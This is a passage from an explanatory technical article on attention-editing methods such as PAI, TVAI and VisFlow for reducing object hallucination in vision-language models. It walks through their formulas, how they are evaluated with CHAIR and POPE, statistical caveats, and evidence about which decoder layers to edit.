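# Editing attention weights to reduce hallucination: why the choice of layers is fragile

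## How a vision-language model attends to an image, and how its false objects are counted

A vision-language model is a language model that also receives an image and can describe it or answer questions about it. These models often name things that are not in the picture, which researchers call object hallucination. Attention is the calculation that sets how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. One family of remedies, called attention editing, changes this calculation while the model answers, without new data or retraining. Because these models repeat the calculation in dozens of layers, researchers must choose which layers to edit. Most published methods fix the layers by hand on a few small open models, and a range of layers found on one model may not suit another.

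### From picture to answer

*Paying More Attention to Image* (Liu, Zheng and Chen, 2024) describes the usual design as an image encoder, followed by a projector and a language decoder, which is an ordinary language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each one into a vector of numbers. The projector converts those vectors into image tokens, which are in the format the decoder uses for words. The image tokens join the tokens of the user's prompt in a single sequence, and the decoder processes both kinds in the same way.

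Projectors come in two kinds. A linear projector converts each of the encoder's vectors into one token. The original LLaVA model, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), did this with a single learned matrix, but the literature also calls small two-layer networks "linear" if they keep the one-for-one conversion. A resampler compresses the encoder's vectors into fewer tokens. The best-known resampler, the Q-Former of *BLIP-2* (2023), uses 32 learned query vectors to gather information from all the patches and outputs 32 tokens, however many patches there are.

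The choice between a linear projector and a resampler matters when editing attention. With a linear projector, each image token corresponds to a place in the image, though the encoder has already mixed in some information from elsewhere. A resampler's tokens have no fixed place, and far fewer of them share the attention the image gets.

The decoder is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a second step then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the output layer turns the newest token's vector into a probability for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The model appends one of these words or fragments to the sequence and runs again.

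### The attention calculation

Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads. For one head $h$, the formula is

$$A_h = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_h K_h^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O_h = A_h V_h .$$

The head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of $Q_h$, $K_h$ and $V_h$. To process the newest token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token so far and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. This gives one raw score per token, called the attention logit. Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. This gives the attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum.

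Suppose there are three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the second logit from 1 to 2 would change the weights to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first token would lose almost a third of its weight, although its logit stayed the same. Extra attention to an image therefore reduces attention to something else, such as the prompt or the words already written.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, measure how much attention the image gets by adding up the weights that a newly generated token places on all image tokens. They compute this sum for each head in each layer and call it the visual attention ratio; a plainer name is image attention share. A large number of image tokens does not guarantee a large share. In the LLaVA set-up that Liu and colleagues examined, the input held 576 image tokens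 and 21 instruction tokens, so the image made up about 96% of the sequence before the answer began, but they found that it did not receive substantial attention.

### Three models from 2023

Most of the evidence on attention editing comes from three models, all built on Vicuna, a chat version of Meta's LLaMA.

The oldest of the three models comes from *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which froze the language model and BLIP-2's ready-made encoder and Q-Former, and trained only one linear layer between the Q-Former and the language model. *Shikra* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used one linear layer and no resampler, and also trained the language model, so that users could refer to regions of a picture by their coordinates. The newest model, LLaVA-1.5, comes from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which replaced LLaVA's single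 matrix with a two-layer network and raised the image resolution to 336 by 336 pixels. With patches of 14 pixels a side, that makes 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens.

| Model | Released | Projector | Image tokens | Decoder layers (7B version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | April 2023 | Q-Former resampler, then one linear layer | 32 | 32 |
| Shikra | June 2023 | one linear layer | 256 | 32 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | October 2023 | two-layer network, one for one | 576 | 32 |

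The layer counts come from LLaMA, whose 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers with 32 heads each and whose 13-billion version has 40 layers with 40 heads each (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023). A 7B model therefore runs 1,024 attention calculations for every token it generates, and a 13B model runs 1,600. Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer of a 7B LLaMA model is layer 31. Parameter count alone does not determine the number of layers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Gemma-7B, a Google model, at 28 layers and 16 heads, so "layer 15" is roughly the middle of LLaMA-7B but somewhat past the middle of Gemma-7B.

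These models are old by the standards of 2026, and nobody would choose them today for their quality. Researchers seem to keep using them mostly for convenience. Attention editing requires access to the weights, which rules out models that companies offer only through an interface. Researchers probably pass over newer open models because they need to compare a new method's results with those of older methods. LLaVA-1.5 also takes little compute to reproduce. Liu and colleagues trained the 13B version on public data in about a day on eight GPUs and offered it as a reference for later research. LLaVA-1.5 still serves that purpose. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), which proposes a new way of feeding image features into the decoder, uses LLaVA-1.5-7B as one of its test models.

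The three models differ in projector and training, but their decoders, where the editing happens, come from a single family. Liu and colleagues, who present the editing method PAI in *Paying More Attention to Image*, acknowledge as a limitation that the neglect of image tokens they observed might come from LLaMA. A layer range that works on all three models has therefore been tested less broadly than three successes would normally imply.

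Researchers have also edited attention in text-only models. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) steers attention towards the key passages of a supplied text, and *COMPASS* (2025) rescales attention heads when a detector signals a high risk of hallucination. But most of the evidence on which layers to edit comes from models that take images.

### Picking the next word

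The decoder outputs probabilities, and a separate rule turns them into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several (five, in most of these papers) candidate sequences and returns the one with the highest total probability. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold.

The decoding rule itself affects the error rate. On unedited LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues found false objects in 46.6% of captions with greedy decoding, 46.4% with beam search and 58.2% with nucleus sampling. A comparison between methods that used different decoding rules is therefore of little use.

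### Counting false objects

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines object hallucination as a description containing objects inconsistent with the image or absent from it. The paper does not cover errors of number, colour and position, and neither do the two standard tests.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced the older test, CHAIR, which uses COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. A program uses a list of synonyms to map the words in a model's caption to 80 object types ("player" counts as a person, and "hot dog" does not count as a dog). It then compares these with the objects known to be in the image, which come from both COCO's labels and captions that people wrote for the same picture. With either source alone, the program marked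 correct words as false, because COCO labels only dining tables while people also call a coffee table a table, and because people rarely mention everything in view.

Two percentages come out:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with at least one false object}}{\text{all captions}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{false objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} .$$

The caption "A man sits on a bench with his dog, next to a bicycle and a handbag" names five objects from the 80 types: person, bench, dog, bicycle and handbag. If only the handbag is missing from the picture, one of the five objects is false, so the caption's CHAIR_I is 20%. Its CHAIR_S is 100%, because the whole caption counts as false whether it has one false object or five. If the caption also mentioned a lamp that wasn't in the picture, neither score would change, since lamps are not among the 80 types.

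A model can get a perfect CHAIR score by saying very little, so papers often add an object F1 score, which combines precision (the share of named objects that are present) with recall (the share of present objects that the caption names). Suppose the same picture also contains a car and a backpack, for six objects in all. The caption names four of them and one absent object, so its precision is 4/5, its recall is 4/6 and its F1 is 73%. The caption "A man with a dog" names no false objects, so both its CHAIR scores are zero, but its recall is only 2/6 and its F1 falls to 50%. A drop in CHAIR is therefore better evidence of improvement when F1 holds steady.

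CHAIR_S depends heavily on caption length. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption" of the same kind of image, the average length rose from 64 to 91 words and CHAIR_S rose from 32.7 to 62.7. Jiang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed on LLaVA-1.5-7B and raised the maximum length from 64 to 128 tokens, which increased CHAIR_S from 23.8 to 52.4. An edit that shortens captions will therefore appear to reduce hallucination when measured by CHAIR_S.

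Partly for this reason, researchers have settled on one setup that uses 500 random COCO images, the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail," and a limit of 512 tokens. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses that prompt and limit.

The other test, POPE, by Li and colleagues, asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of using free text. Half the questions are about objects that are present and half about objects that are not. POPE picks the absent objects at random in the random split, from the dataset's most frequent objects in the popular split, and from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture in the adversarial split. The last two splits test for a bias that Li and colleagues had measured in four models, where about half of the false objects were among COCO's ten most frequent types. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with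 Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives the usual size as 500 images per split with six questions each, which makes 9,000 questions on COCO, or 27,000 with two further datasets.

POPE is scored by accuracy and F1, with "yes" as the positive answer. A model that always answers yes gets 50% accuracy but an F1 of 67%. The original LLaVA came close to this on the random split, where it answered yes to 95% of the questions and got an accuracy of 54% and an F1 of 69%. In its own paper, LLaVA-1.5-7B has F1 scores of 87.3%, 86.1% and 84.2% on the random, popular and adversarial splits. POPE asks for one-word answers, whereas false objects in captions tend to accumulate as the text gets longer, so an edit can improve POPE scores while barely changing the results on captions, or the reverse.

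### How far a 500-caption score can move by chance

Five hundred captions is a small sample. If the true rate is $p$ and the test uses $n$ captions, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p$ near 50% and $n = 500$, that is 4.4 percentage points. When two scores come from independent samples, their margins combine, so the scores must differ by about 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

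Unedited baselines show the problem well, because no method is involved. These are the CHAIR_S values for the plain models under greedy decoding, twice from the PAI paper (its main comparison and its test of settings) and once from Jiang and colleagues:

| Model | PAI, main comparison | PAI, test of settings | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.6 | 46.2 | 53.0 |
| Shikra | 51.2 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
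| MiniGPT-4 | 32.8 | 31.6 | 31.8 |

Greedy decoding is not random, so the same model should get almost the same score each time it is run on the same images. The 5-point difference for Shikra within one paper must therefore come from different images, a different set-up or a mistake. Between the two papers, the scores for LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra each differ by 6.4 points, which is about the most that chance could explain. Comparing an edited model's score from one paper with a baseline from the other can therefore show a "gain" of that size even if the edit has no effect.

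Some of the oddities are probably mistakes. For unedited MiniGPT-4 with beam search, the PAI paper reports a CHAIR_S of 46.6 and a CHAIR_I of 13.4, the same figures it gives for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding. Jiang and colleagues measured 29.2 and 9.9 for MiniGPT-4.

The 6-point rule is too strict when both runs use the same 500 images, as an edited and an unedited run within one paper normally do. The margin of error then depends on how many captions switch between having false objects and having none, and it shrinks with fewer switches. If an edit removes all false objects from 60 captions and adds some to 40 that had none, CHAIR_S falls by 4 points with a margin of 3.9, so the drop is barely distinguishable from zero. Neither paper's results tables include the number of switches, so readers cannot calculate this margin.

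The largest reported effects are much larger than the sampling error. PAI lowers LLaVA-1.5's score from 46.6 to 24.8 under greedy decoding. Sampling error becomes an obstacle when comparing two edits, or two neighbouring ranges of layers, because their scores often differ by only a point or two.

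## Editing attention weights: the calculation, the strength setting and the first layer rule

PAI, short for "Pay Attention to Image", is a useful example of an attention edit because later methods reuse its formula or its layer rule. It increases the newest token's attention to the image, starting at a certain decoder layer, and then corrects the output scores. Liu and colleagues designed it after noticing an odd behaviour in LLaVA.

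### Text inertia

When Liu and colleagues removed the image partway through a caption, LLaVA sometimes still named the same false object. They called this text inertia and tested three models for it. The models described a sample of 500 COCO images, and the researchers used CHAIR to identify the false objects. For each one, they cut the caption off just before the object and gave the model the instruction and the shortened caption, but no image. GPT-4 then judged whether the object or a synonym appeared in the next ten tokens. The researchers described the cases where it did as a substantial proportion of all false objects.

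The test covers only false objects, but the text can make real objects predictable too. Without an image, a model that has just written "a man riding a" may well continue with "bicycle", and "bicycle" may well be right. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) partly addresses this. It groups the words of captions for 500 COCO images by how much the image affects them. The words that the image barely affects include most of the false objects and most of the real ones. Predictability from the text is therefore a poor sign that an object is false, and a method that penalises predictable words risks suppressing real objects too. The image also still influences the test through the shortened caption, which the model wrote while the image was present.

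Other papers have nonetheless taken up the idea. *Conscious Gaze* (2025) names text inertia as a dominant cause of hallucination, and *NoLan* (2026) traces false objects mainly to the language decoder's expectations rather than to the image encoder. In *Modality Bias in LVLMs*, Zheng and Zhang (2025) found a mixed pattern in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat. When these models named a false object in a caption, their attention went mostly to the image and little went to the user's text. When they answered a yes-or-no question wrongly, most of it went to the user's text and little to the image. The caption result can be consistent with text inertia, because Zheng and Zhang's text measure covers the user's prompt but not the words the model has already written. But high image attention during these errors is awkward for a method that assumes the image gets too little.

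### The edit

PAI changes the attention logits. If $A_{n,j}$ is the logit between the newest token $n$ and the image token $j$, the edit is

$$A_{n,j} \;\leftarrow\; A_{n,j} + \alpha\,|A_{n,j}| \qquad \text{for every image token } j .$$

The strength setting $\alpha$ is a number chosen in advance. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a logit of 2 becomes 3. Softmax then runs as usual on the whole row. The logits of text tokens and the attention between image tokens don't change. The method repeats the same edit for the next token.

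The edit changes every head in a chosen layer. An earlier method for text-only models, inference-time intervention, ranked the heads and changed only the highest-ranked ones. Liu and colleagues argued that they could skip the ranking because heads with low attention values for the image receive a smaller boost. They also described the edit as strengthening attention in its original direction.

Both claims hold for positive logits but fail for negative ones, because the formula uses the logit's absolute value. If two image tokens have logits 6 and 2, the first gets about 55 times the weight of the second. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the logits become 9 and 3, and the ratio grows to about 400. If the logits are instead −2 and −6, the ratio is again about 55, but the edit changes them to −1 and −3, and the ratio shrinks to about 7. The token with the lower logit gets the bigger boost, so the edit flattens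 the head's attention instead of sharpening it.

### Why alpha does not carry over

The absolute value also makes $\alpha$ hard to transfer from one model to another. The calculation below follows directly from Liu and colleagues' formula but is not their own.

Suppose the image tokens together hold a share $s$ of a head's attention and all have the same logit $a$. The edit multiplies each image token's weight by $e^{\alpha|a|}$ before softmax rescales the row, so the new share is

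$$s' = \frac{s\,e^{\alpha|a|}}{s\,e^{\alpha|a|} + (1-s)} .$$

If $s$ is 0.20, $a$ is 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the multiplier is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ and the share rises to about 0.40.

Subtracting 6 from every logit in the head, for text and image tokens alike, doesn't change the unedited attention weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The image's share is still 0.20. But the image logits are now −4, so the multiplier is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the same $\alpha$ raises the share to about 0.65. With a different shift that puts the image logits at 0, the edit has no effect.

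| Image logits before | Image logits after | Image share before | Image share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| −4 | −2 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The model's outputs are identical with any of these three heads until someone edits the attention, so training does not directly favor one over another. Two models, or two heads in one model, can therefore have similar attention weights and respond very differently to $\alpha = 0.5$. Real heads have a spread of logits rather than a single value, so the exact numbers differ, but the problem remains. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of $\alpha$ on a new model would have to look at its logits, not just its image attention share.

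### Waiting for the attention sink

PAI does not edit the earliest layers. The reason involves attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little relevant information. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful to it, and the weight then often goes to the start-of-sequence token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) traces sinks to this sum-to-one rule. Designs without the rule score each pair of tokens independently, and sinks cannot form in them.

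Liu and colleagues mapped the attention on the opening marker for every head and layer of their three models and saw no clear sink in the shallow layers. They took a sink as a sign of spare attention that could be moved to the image. The arithmetic partly supports this. When the image's share rises, softmax reduces the other tokens' shares in proportion to their size. If the image's share doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 in a head where a sink holds 0.70 and the text 0.10, the sink loses about 0.18 and the text only 0.03. In a head with no sink, the text loses the full 0.20.

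The paper is less clear about how PAI chooses the first layer to edit. It describes judging this from the similarity of hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, but gives no threshold. In the code that Liu and colleagues released, the user sets the start and end layers by hand, and the example commands use 2 and 32. The last layer of a 7B LLaMA model is layer 31, so the end number must be exclusive, and these commands edit every layer except 0 and 1. If the published experiments used the same numbers, the rule amounts to skipping those two layers.

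*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, by Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, gives some independent support for a change at about that depth. They looked at how much attention image tokens in LLaVA receive from one another. In layers 0 and 1 the image tokens interacted broadly, and from layer 2 a few drew far more attention than the rest. The paper's image edit also starts at layer 2.

### Subtracting the image-free run

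The last part of PAI acts on the output. At each step the model runs a second time on the instruction and the caption so far, without the image. Both runs give every word in the vocabulary a raw score, and PAI combines the two:

$$\text{final score} = \gamma \cdot \text{score with image} - (\gamma - 1)\cdot \text{score without image} .$$

This is a form of contrastive decoding, which subtracts the predictions of a weakened run from those of the normal run. Liu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1.1 for all models, reasoning that text inertia does not depend on the number of image tokens.

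Suppose "handbag" scores 4.0 with the image and 5.0 without it, while "wall" scores 3.9 with the image and 2.0 without. In a normal run, the model would choose "handbag". After the subtraction, "handbag" has 1.1 × 4.0 − 0.1 × 5.0 = 3.90 and "wall" has 1.1 × 3.9 − 0.1 × 2.0 = 4.09, so the model chooses "wall". With $\gamma$ at 1.1 the correction is small and can change the choice only when the original scores are close, as they are here.

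### What PAI achieved

For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.6 for Shikra and 0.2 for MiniGPT-4. These are the CHAIR_S scores before and after:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46.6 → 24.8 | 32.8 → 26.3 | 51.2 → 37.6 |
| Beam search | 46.4 → 21.8 | see below | 53.0 → 35.8 |
| Nucleus sampling | 58.2 → 43.4 | 32.7 → 26.7 | 57.9 → 49.9 |

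The missing cell is the probable mistake noted earlier: its edited scores, like its baseline, match LLaVA's under greedy decoding.

On MiniGPT-4 the drop is about 6 points, close to the smallest difference detectable with 500 captions if the two runs are independent. PAI is less effective with nucleus sampling on LLaVA and Shikra. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the false words, though less likely than before, remain in the pool the model samples from. OPERA, a rival method that modifies beam search, scored 44.6 on LLaVA and 36.8 on Shikra, where it practically ties with PAI.

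The gain was also smaller on the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5, where CHAIR_S fell from 44.0 to 33.0, half the drop on the 7B version. The appendix with this result does not list the $\alpha$ or start layer used, so the smaller gain may come from settings poorly matched to the model rather than from its size.

Results outside captions were modest. On POPE, LLaVA's average accuracy with greedy decoding rose from 84.8% to 85.8%. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 harder questions, answers about attributes and whole scenes improved, but answers about comparisons and spatial relations did not noticeably change. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4V to give captions of 50 images grades out of 10. The accuracy grade rose for all three models (from 5.62 to 6.46 for LLaVA). The detail grade hardly changed, though it fell from 5.25 to 5.05 for Shikra.

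Neither CHAIR nor POPE measures how well the captions read. One of the paper's sample captions describes a train covered in graffiti. The unedited version adds a person and a bench. The edited version drops both but states four times that the train is parked. *AdaIAT* (2026) starts from the concern that attention edits make descriptions repetitive.

### A narrow usable range

Liu and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ with greedy decoding, keeping the layer rule and $\gamma = 1.1$. Each cell gives CHAIR_S and then object F1, with the chosen setting in bold:

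| $\alpha$ | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 46.2 / 75.9 | 31.6 / 69.4 | 56.2 / 74.6 |
| 0.1 | 47.4 / 76.9 | 25.0 / 69.9 | 56.4 / 75.7 |
| 0.2 | 47.4 / 76.9 | **21.2 / 70.3** | 57.2 / 75.2 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 / 76.9 | 15.1 / 67.4 | 55.2 / 75.3 |
| 0.5 | **24.6 / 74.7** | 5.4 / 61.5 | 51.6 / 75.8 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 / 62.6 | run ended | **37.2 / 76.7** |
| 0.7 | run ended | – | 14.4 / 64.9 |

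On LLaVA, strengths up to 0.4 change almost nothing. At 0.5 the rate of captions with false objects nearly halves, and at 0.6 it falls to 7.8, but F1 also drops by 13 points. If we take 100 minus CHAIR_I as a rough measure of precision, recall is about 68% for the unedited model, 62% at 0.5 and 47% at 0.6. This suggests that at 0.6 the model avoids false objects largely by leaving out real ones. At 0.7 the answers became so unbalanced that the researchers stopped the run.

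Small increases in $\alpha$ are likely to have large effects, because each extra 0.1 multiplies the ratio of image attention to all other attention by $e^{0.1|a|}$. If the logits have size 10, that is a factor of 2.7 per step, and the edit is repeated in successive layers.

None of the three chosen settings would work well on all the models. LLaVA's 0.5 barely helps Shikra (51.6 against 56.2) and lowers MiniGPT-4's F1 by 8 points. Shikra's 0.6 badly degrades LLaVA's captions and is too high for MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4's 0.2 has no visible effect on either of the others. The example commands in Liu and colleagues' released code use 0.2 and leave the model's name blank. Based on the paper's figures, anyone who fills in LLaVA and changes nothing else should expect no improvement in captions.

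Liu and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the number of image tokens and partly to how each model distributes its attention before editing. The token counts do not match the order of the $\alpha$ values, since Shikra has fewer image tokens than LLaVA but a higher $\alpha$. The second explanation fits the calculation above better, provided that "distribution" includes the level of the logits as well as the weights. Liu and colleagues do not mention using a separate set of images to choose $\alpha$, so the published scores may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

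Even at a fixed setting, the reported gain differs between parts of the paper. MiniGPT-4 at 0.2 scores 26.3 in the main comparison and 21.2 in this test. Shikra's edited scores are nearly the same (37.6 and 37.2), but its baselines differ, so its improvement is either 14 or 19 points. The F1 for LLaVA at 0.5 is 74.7 in this test and 75.7 in the test of $\gamma$.

Changing $\gamma$ mattered much less for two of the models. Between 1.1 and 2.0, LLaVA's CHAIR_S stayed between 23.4 and 25.0 and Shikra's between 37.2 and 40.6. MiniGPT-4's fell steadily from 21.2 to 8.4, while its F1 dropped from 70.3 to 64.3. All of these runs use both the attention edit and the subtraction, so they don't isolate the effect of either. But at $\alpha = 0.1$, where the edit is weakest and the subtraction is still in place, LLaVA and Shikra score no better than unedited, while MiniGPT-4 has already improved by more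 than 6 points. The attention edit therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement on LLaVA and Shikra, and the subtraction for a good part of it on MiniGPT-4.

Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler edit, adding 1.0 to every image logit, whatever its value. The effect of a constant on the image share does not depend on where the logits lie, so this edit avoids the problem in the worked example. But it did badly, raising CHAIR_S from 46.2 to 52.8 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 44.0 to 46.6 on the 13B version. They concluded that a uniform boost is less effective than one in proportion to the original values. However, they compared only one constant with an $\alpha$ they had tuned, and a larger constant might have closed the gap. In the worked example with logits of 2, the two edits are the same, so their very different results on LLaVA suggest that its image logits are mostly far from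 2.

### What happens without the layer rule

Liu and colleagues tested the layer rule by comparing it with an edit to all layers, at each model's chosen $\alpha$. Each cell again gives CHAIR_S and F1:

| | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 46.2 / 75.9 | 31.6 / 69.4 | 56.2 / 74.6 |
| Edit with the layer rule | 24.6 / 75.7 | 21.2 / 70.3 | 37.2 / 76.7 |
| Edit in all layers | 20.6 / 71.7 | 22.3 / 70.3 | 56.4 / 74.9 |

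Removing the first layer rule affects the three models differently. LLaVA names fewer false objects but loses 4 points of F1, much as it does when $\alpha$ is too high. MiniGPT-4 barely changes, though its score of 22.3 is impossible with 500 captions, which can only give multiples of 0.2. Shikra loses the whole benefit of the edit.

Shikra's result is the most striking evidence for the rule, but it is hard to explain. When the edit includes the early layers, all the scores return to within 0.3 points of the unedited model's, including CHAIR_I, at 15.7 against 15.8. One would expect an edit that disrupts those layers to make captions worse. The early edit could have happened to cancel the later ones, or the edit could have been off by mistake during the run. Liu and colleagues note the return to the baseline but do not explain it, and a single repeat would help to show which explanation is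 right.

The test also has only two conditions, so it does not show whether layer 2 is better than layer 5 or 10, or whether the edit should continue to the last layer. PAI has no upper layer limit, while the method Jiang and colleagues proposed later in 2024 applies a related edit only in the middle layers.

### What later edits change

Methods since PAI differ in what they alter: the logits, the weights after softmax, or whole heads.

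Zheng and Zhang's method, TVAI, is the closest to the original. It applies PAI's formula to the image logits and also to the logits of the user's text, once the attention sink has appeared. On LLaVA-1.5 the strengths are 0.5 for the image and 0.93 for the text, and other models need different values. CHAIR_S fell from 47.6 to 22.4 on LLaVA-1.5, from 29.6 to 15.4 on MiniGPT-4 and from 46.0 to 35.0 on Shikra.

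Results are even more sensitive to the text setting than to PAI's $\alpha$. Raising it from 0.93 to 1.0 on LLaVA, without TVAI's output correction, lowered CHAIR_S from 27.6 to 7.8 and F1 from 73.4 to 63.3. At 1.0 the formula sets every negative text logit to 0, so a head gives equal weight to all the text tokens it had scored below zero. TVAI's best result on LLaVA also has a lower F1 than the image edit alone, 71.1 against 77.4. That image edit, with PAI's formula and strength of 0.5, lowered CHAIR_S only to 36.8, whereas full PAI reached 24.3 in the same comparison. The two differ in the output correction and perhaps in the layers edited, so $\alpha$ alone does not determine the result, even on a single model.

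VisFlow, a method by Tang and colleagues, edits the attention weights after softmax and then rescales them to sum to 1. It finds image tokens that receive much attention from other image tokens and, for captions, multiplies the text's attention to them by 10. In heads that focus on the system prompt (the fixed instructions that precede the user's own), it cuts the weight on that prompt by 60% for LLaVA. In heads that focus on text, it removes attention to text, but only in layers 0 to 7.

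Multiplying a weight by 10 and rescaling has the same effect as adding 2.3 to the logit, whatever the logits are, so VisFlow avoids the problem with the absolute value. It still needs different settings for different models. Tang and colleagues use weaker suppression on MiniGPT-4 and also drop the image part there, because they consider it ineffective on compressed tokens. Some settings also depend on the test. For image tokens that act as sinks, VisFlow multiplies the weight by 0.4 for captions and by 20 for POPE.

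VisFlow lowered LLaVA's CHAIR_S from 20.0 to 15.0 in captions of at most 64 tokens, while recall rose from 59.1% to 63.1%. All the CHAIR_S scores in that comparison are whole numbers, as they would be with 100 captions. If that is the sample size, a 5-point drop could easily be due to chance. On POPE's adversarial split, F1 rose from 73.5% to 84.4%, but LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 84.2% without any edit in its own paper, so most of that gain may reflect a weak baseline.

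VisFlow reduces attention to text, while TVAI increases attention to the user's part of it. *AdaIAT* increases attention to the words the model has already written, because the analysis behind it found that those words help the model name real objects. All three methods reportedly reduce hallucination, so too much attention to text is unlikely to be the common cause.

Editing a whole head is blunter because it removes or rescales everything the head contributes, whichever tokens it attends to. Tang and colleagues tested this by switching off the top four heads of each type. Switching off the four most image-focused heads raised CHAIR_S from 20.0 to 46.0. Switching off four random heads, or the four that focused most on the system prompt, left it at 20.0. Switching off four text-focused heads in the shallow layers lowered it to 15.0, the same score as the full method, although recall was lower,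 at 57.4%.

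## The view that a middle band of layers is the right place

PAI edits almost every layer of the decoder. Jiang and colleagues think an edit should cover only a band of middle layers, because they found that a word in the caption gets most of its information about the image in those layers. They make the most complete case for this view, because they measured what LLaVA-1.5-7B does in each layer and then tried the same edit inside and outside the band.

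### Four stages in LLaVA-1.5-7B

The measurements come from captions of 2,000 COCO images, which the model wrote with greedy decoding. Jiang and colleagues used COCO's annotations to sort the objects in the captions into 4,397 real and 1,842 false ones. For the real objects, they recorded the image attention share in every layer as the model produced the first token of the word. The share was high in layer 0 and throughout layers 5 to 26.

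They split that long stretch in two with the logit lens, which passes a token's vector from a middle layer directly through the model's output layer to get the most probable word. For image tokens in layers 5 to 18, these words had little to do with the corresponding part of the picture. In layers 19 to 26 the words matched, and in the last five layers many were punctuation marks or conjunctions. The published example covers three regions of one picture, but a second measurement supports the same boundary. The attention steps in layers 5 to 18 add little to the score of the correct object word, and those in layers 19 to 26 add more.

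| Layers | Image attention share | Logit lens on image tokens | Name of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | differs between models | no clear meaning | low-level image processing |
| 5–18 | high | words unrelated to the patch | visual information enrichment |
| 19–26 | high | words that match the patch | semantic refinement |
| 27–31 | low | punctuation, conjunctions | grammar |

On this view, the newest token receives visual information in layers 5 to 18, and layers 19 to 26 interpret it. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that hallucinated objects arise when the token receives too little information in the first stage, or information mixed together from several objects.

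Other researchers have found independent evidence that the middle layers matter. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) blocked the text tokens from attending to the image from a chosen layer onwards. They worked mainly on the 80-layer InternVL2-76B and checked their findings on the far smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the larger model, blocking from layer 40 onwards barely changed which objects the descriptions named, while blocking from layer 20 onwards did great damage. Scaled to a 32-layer model, layers 20 to 40 would be roughly layers 8 to 16, well inside Jiang and colleagues' band. *ClearSight* (2025) also places the merging of image and text in the middle layers and raises image attention there.

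The band's position can differ between models, though. In similar blocking experiments, *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) found that image and text begin to interact later in OneVision, a newer LLaVA model. OneVision still processes the image by itself in layers 6 to 12, so about half the layers in an edit to layers 5 to 18 would come before information from the image reaches the text.

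The boundary at layer 19 is less certain because it depends on the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to vectors from earlier layers. The output layer is made for vectors at the end of the decoder, so it may fail to translate earlier ones that already represent an object. Other papers have found the same pattern, but with the same tool. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found object words in the late layers, and *Encoded but Unused* (2026) found that the image tokens of a plate were decoded as "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onwards.

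Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, used a different method to translate image tokens into words. They ran about 3 million captions through each language model, stored the vectors of the words at several layers, and found the stored words closest to each image token. GPT-5 then judged whether those words fitted the image. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers they studied, the words fitted for 68% of image tokens, against 24% with the logit lens, and they fitted for most tokens even in the early layers. The change that Jiang and colleagues saw at layer 19 may therefore be a change in the format of the vectors rather than the point where the model recognises the object. This doesn't affect Jiang and colleagues' attention measurements, or their test of the edit in different layers.

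### How well image attention separates real from false

To compare real and false objects, Jiang and colleagues averaged the image attention share over the $H$ heads of each layer and added up the layers in the band:

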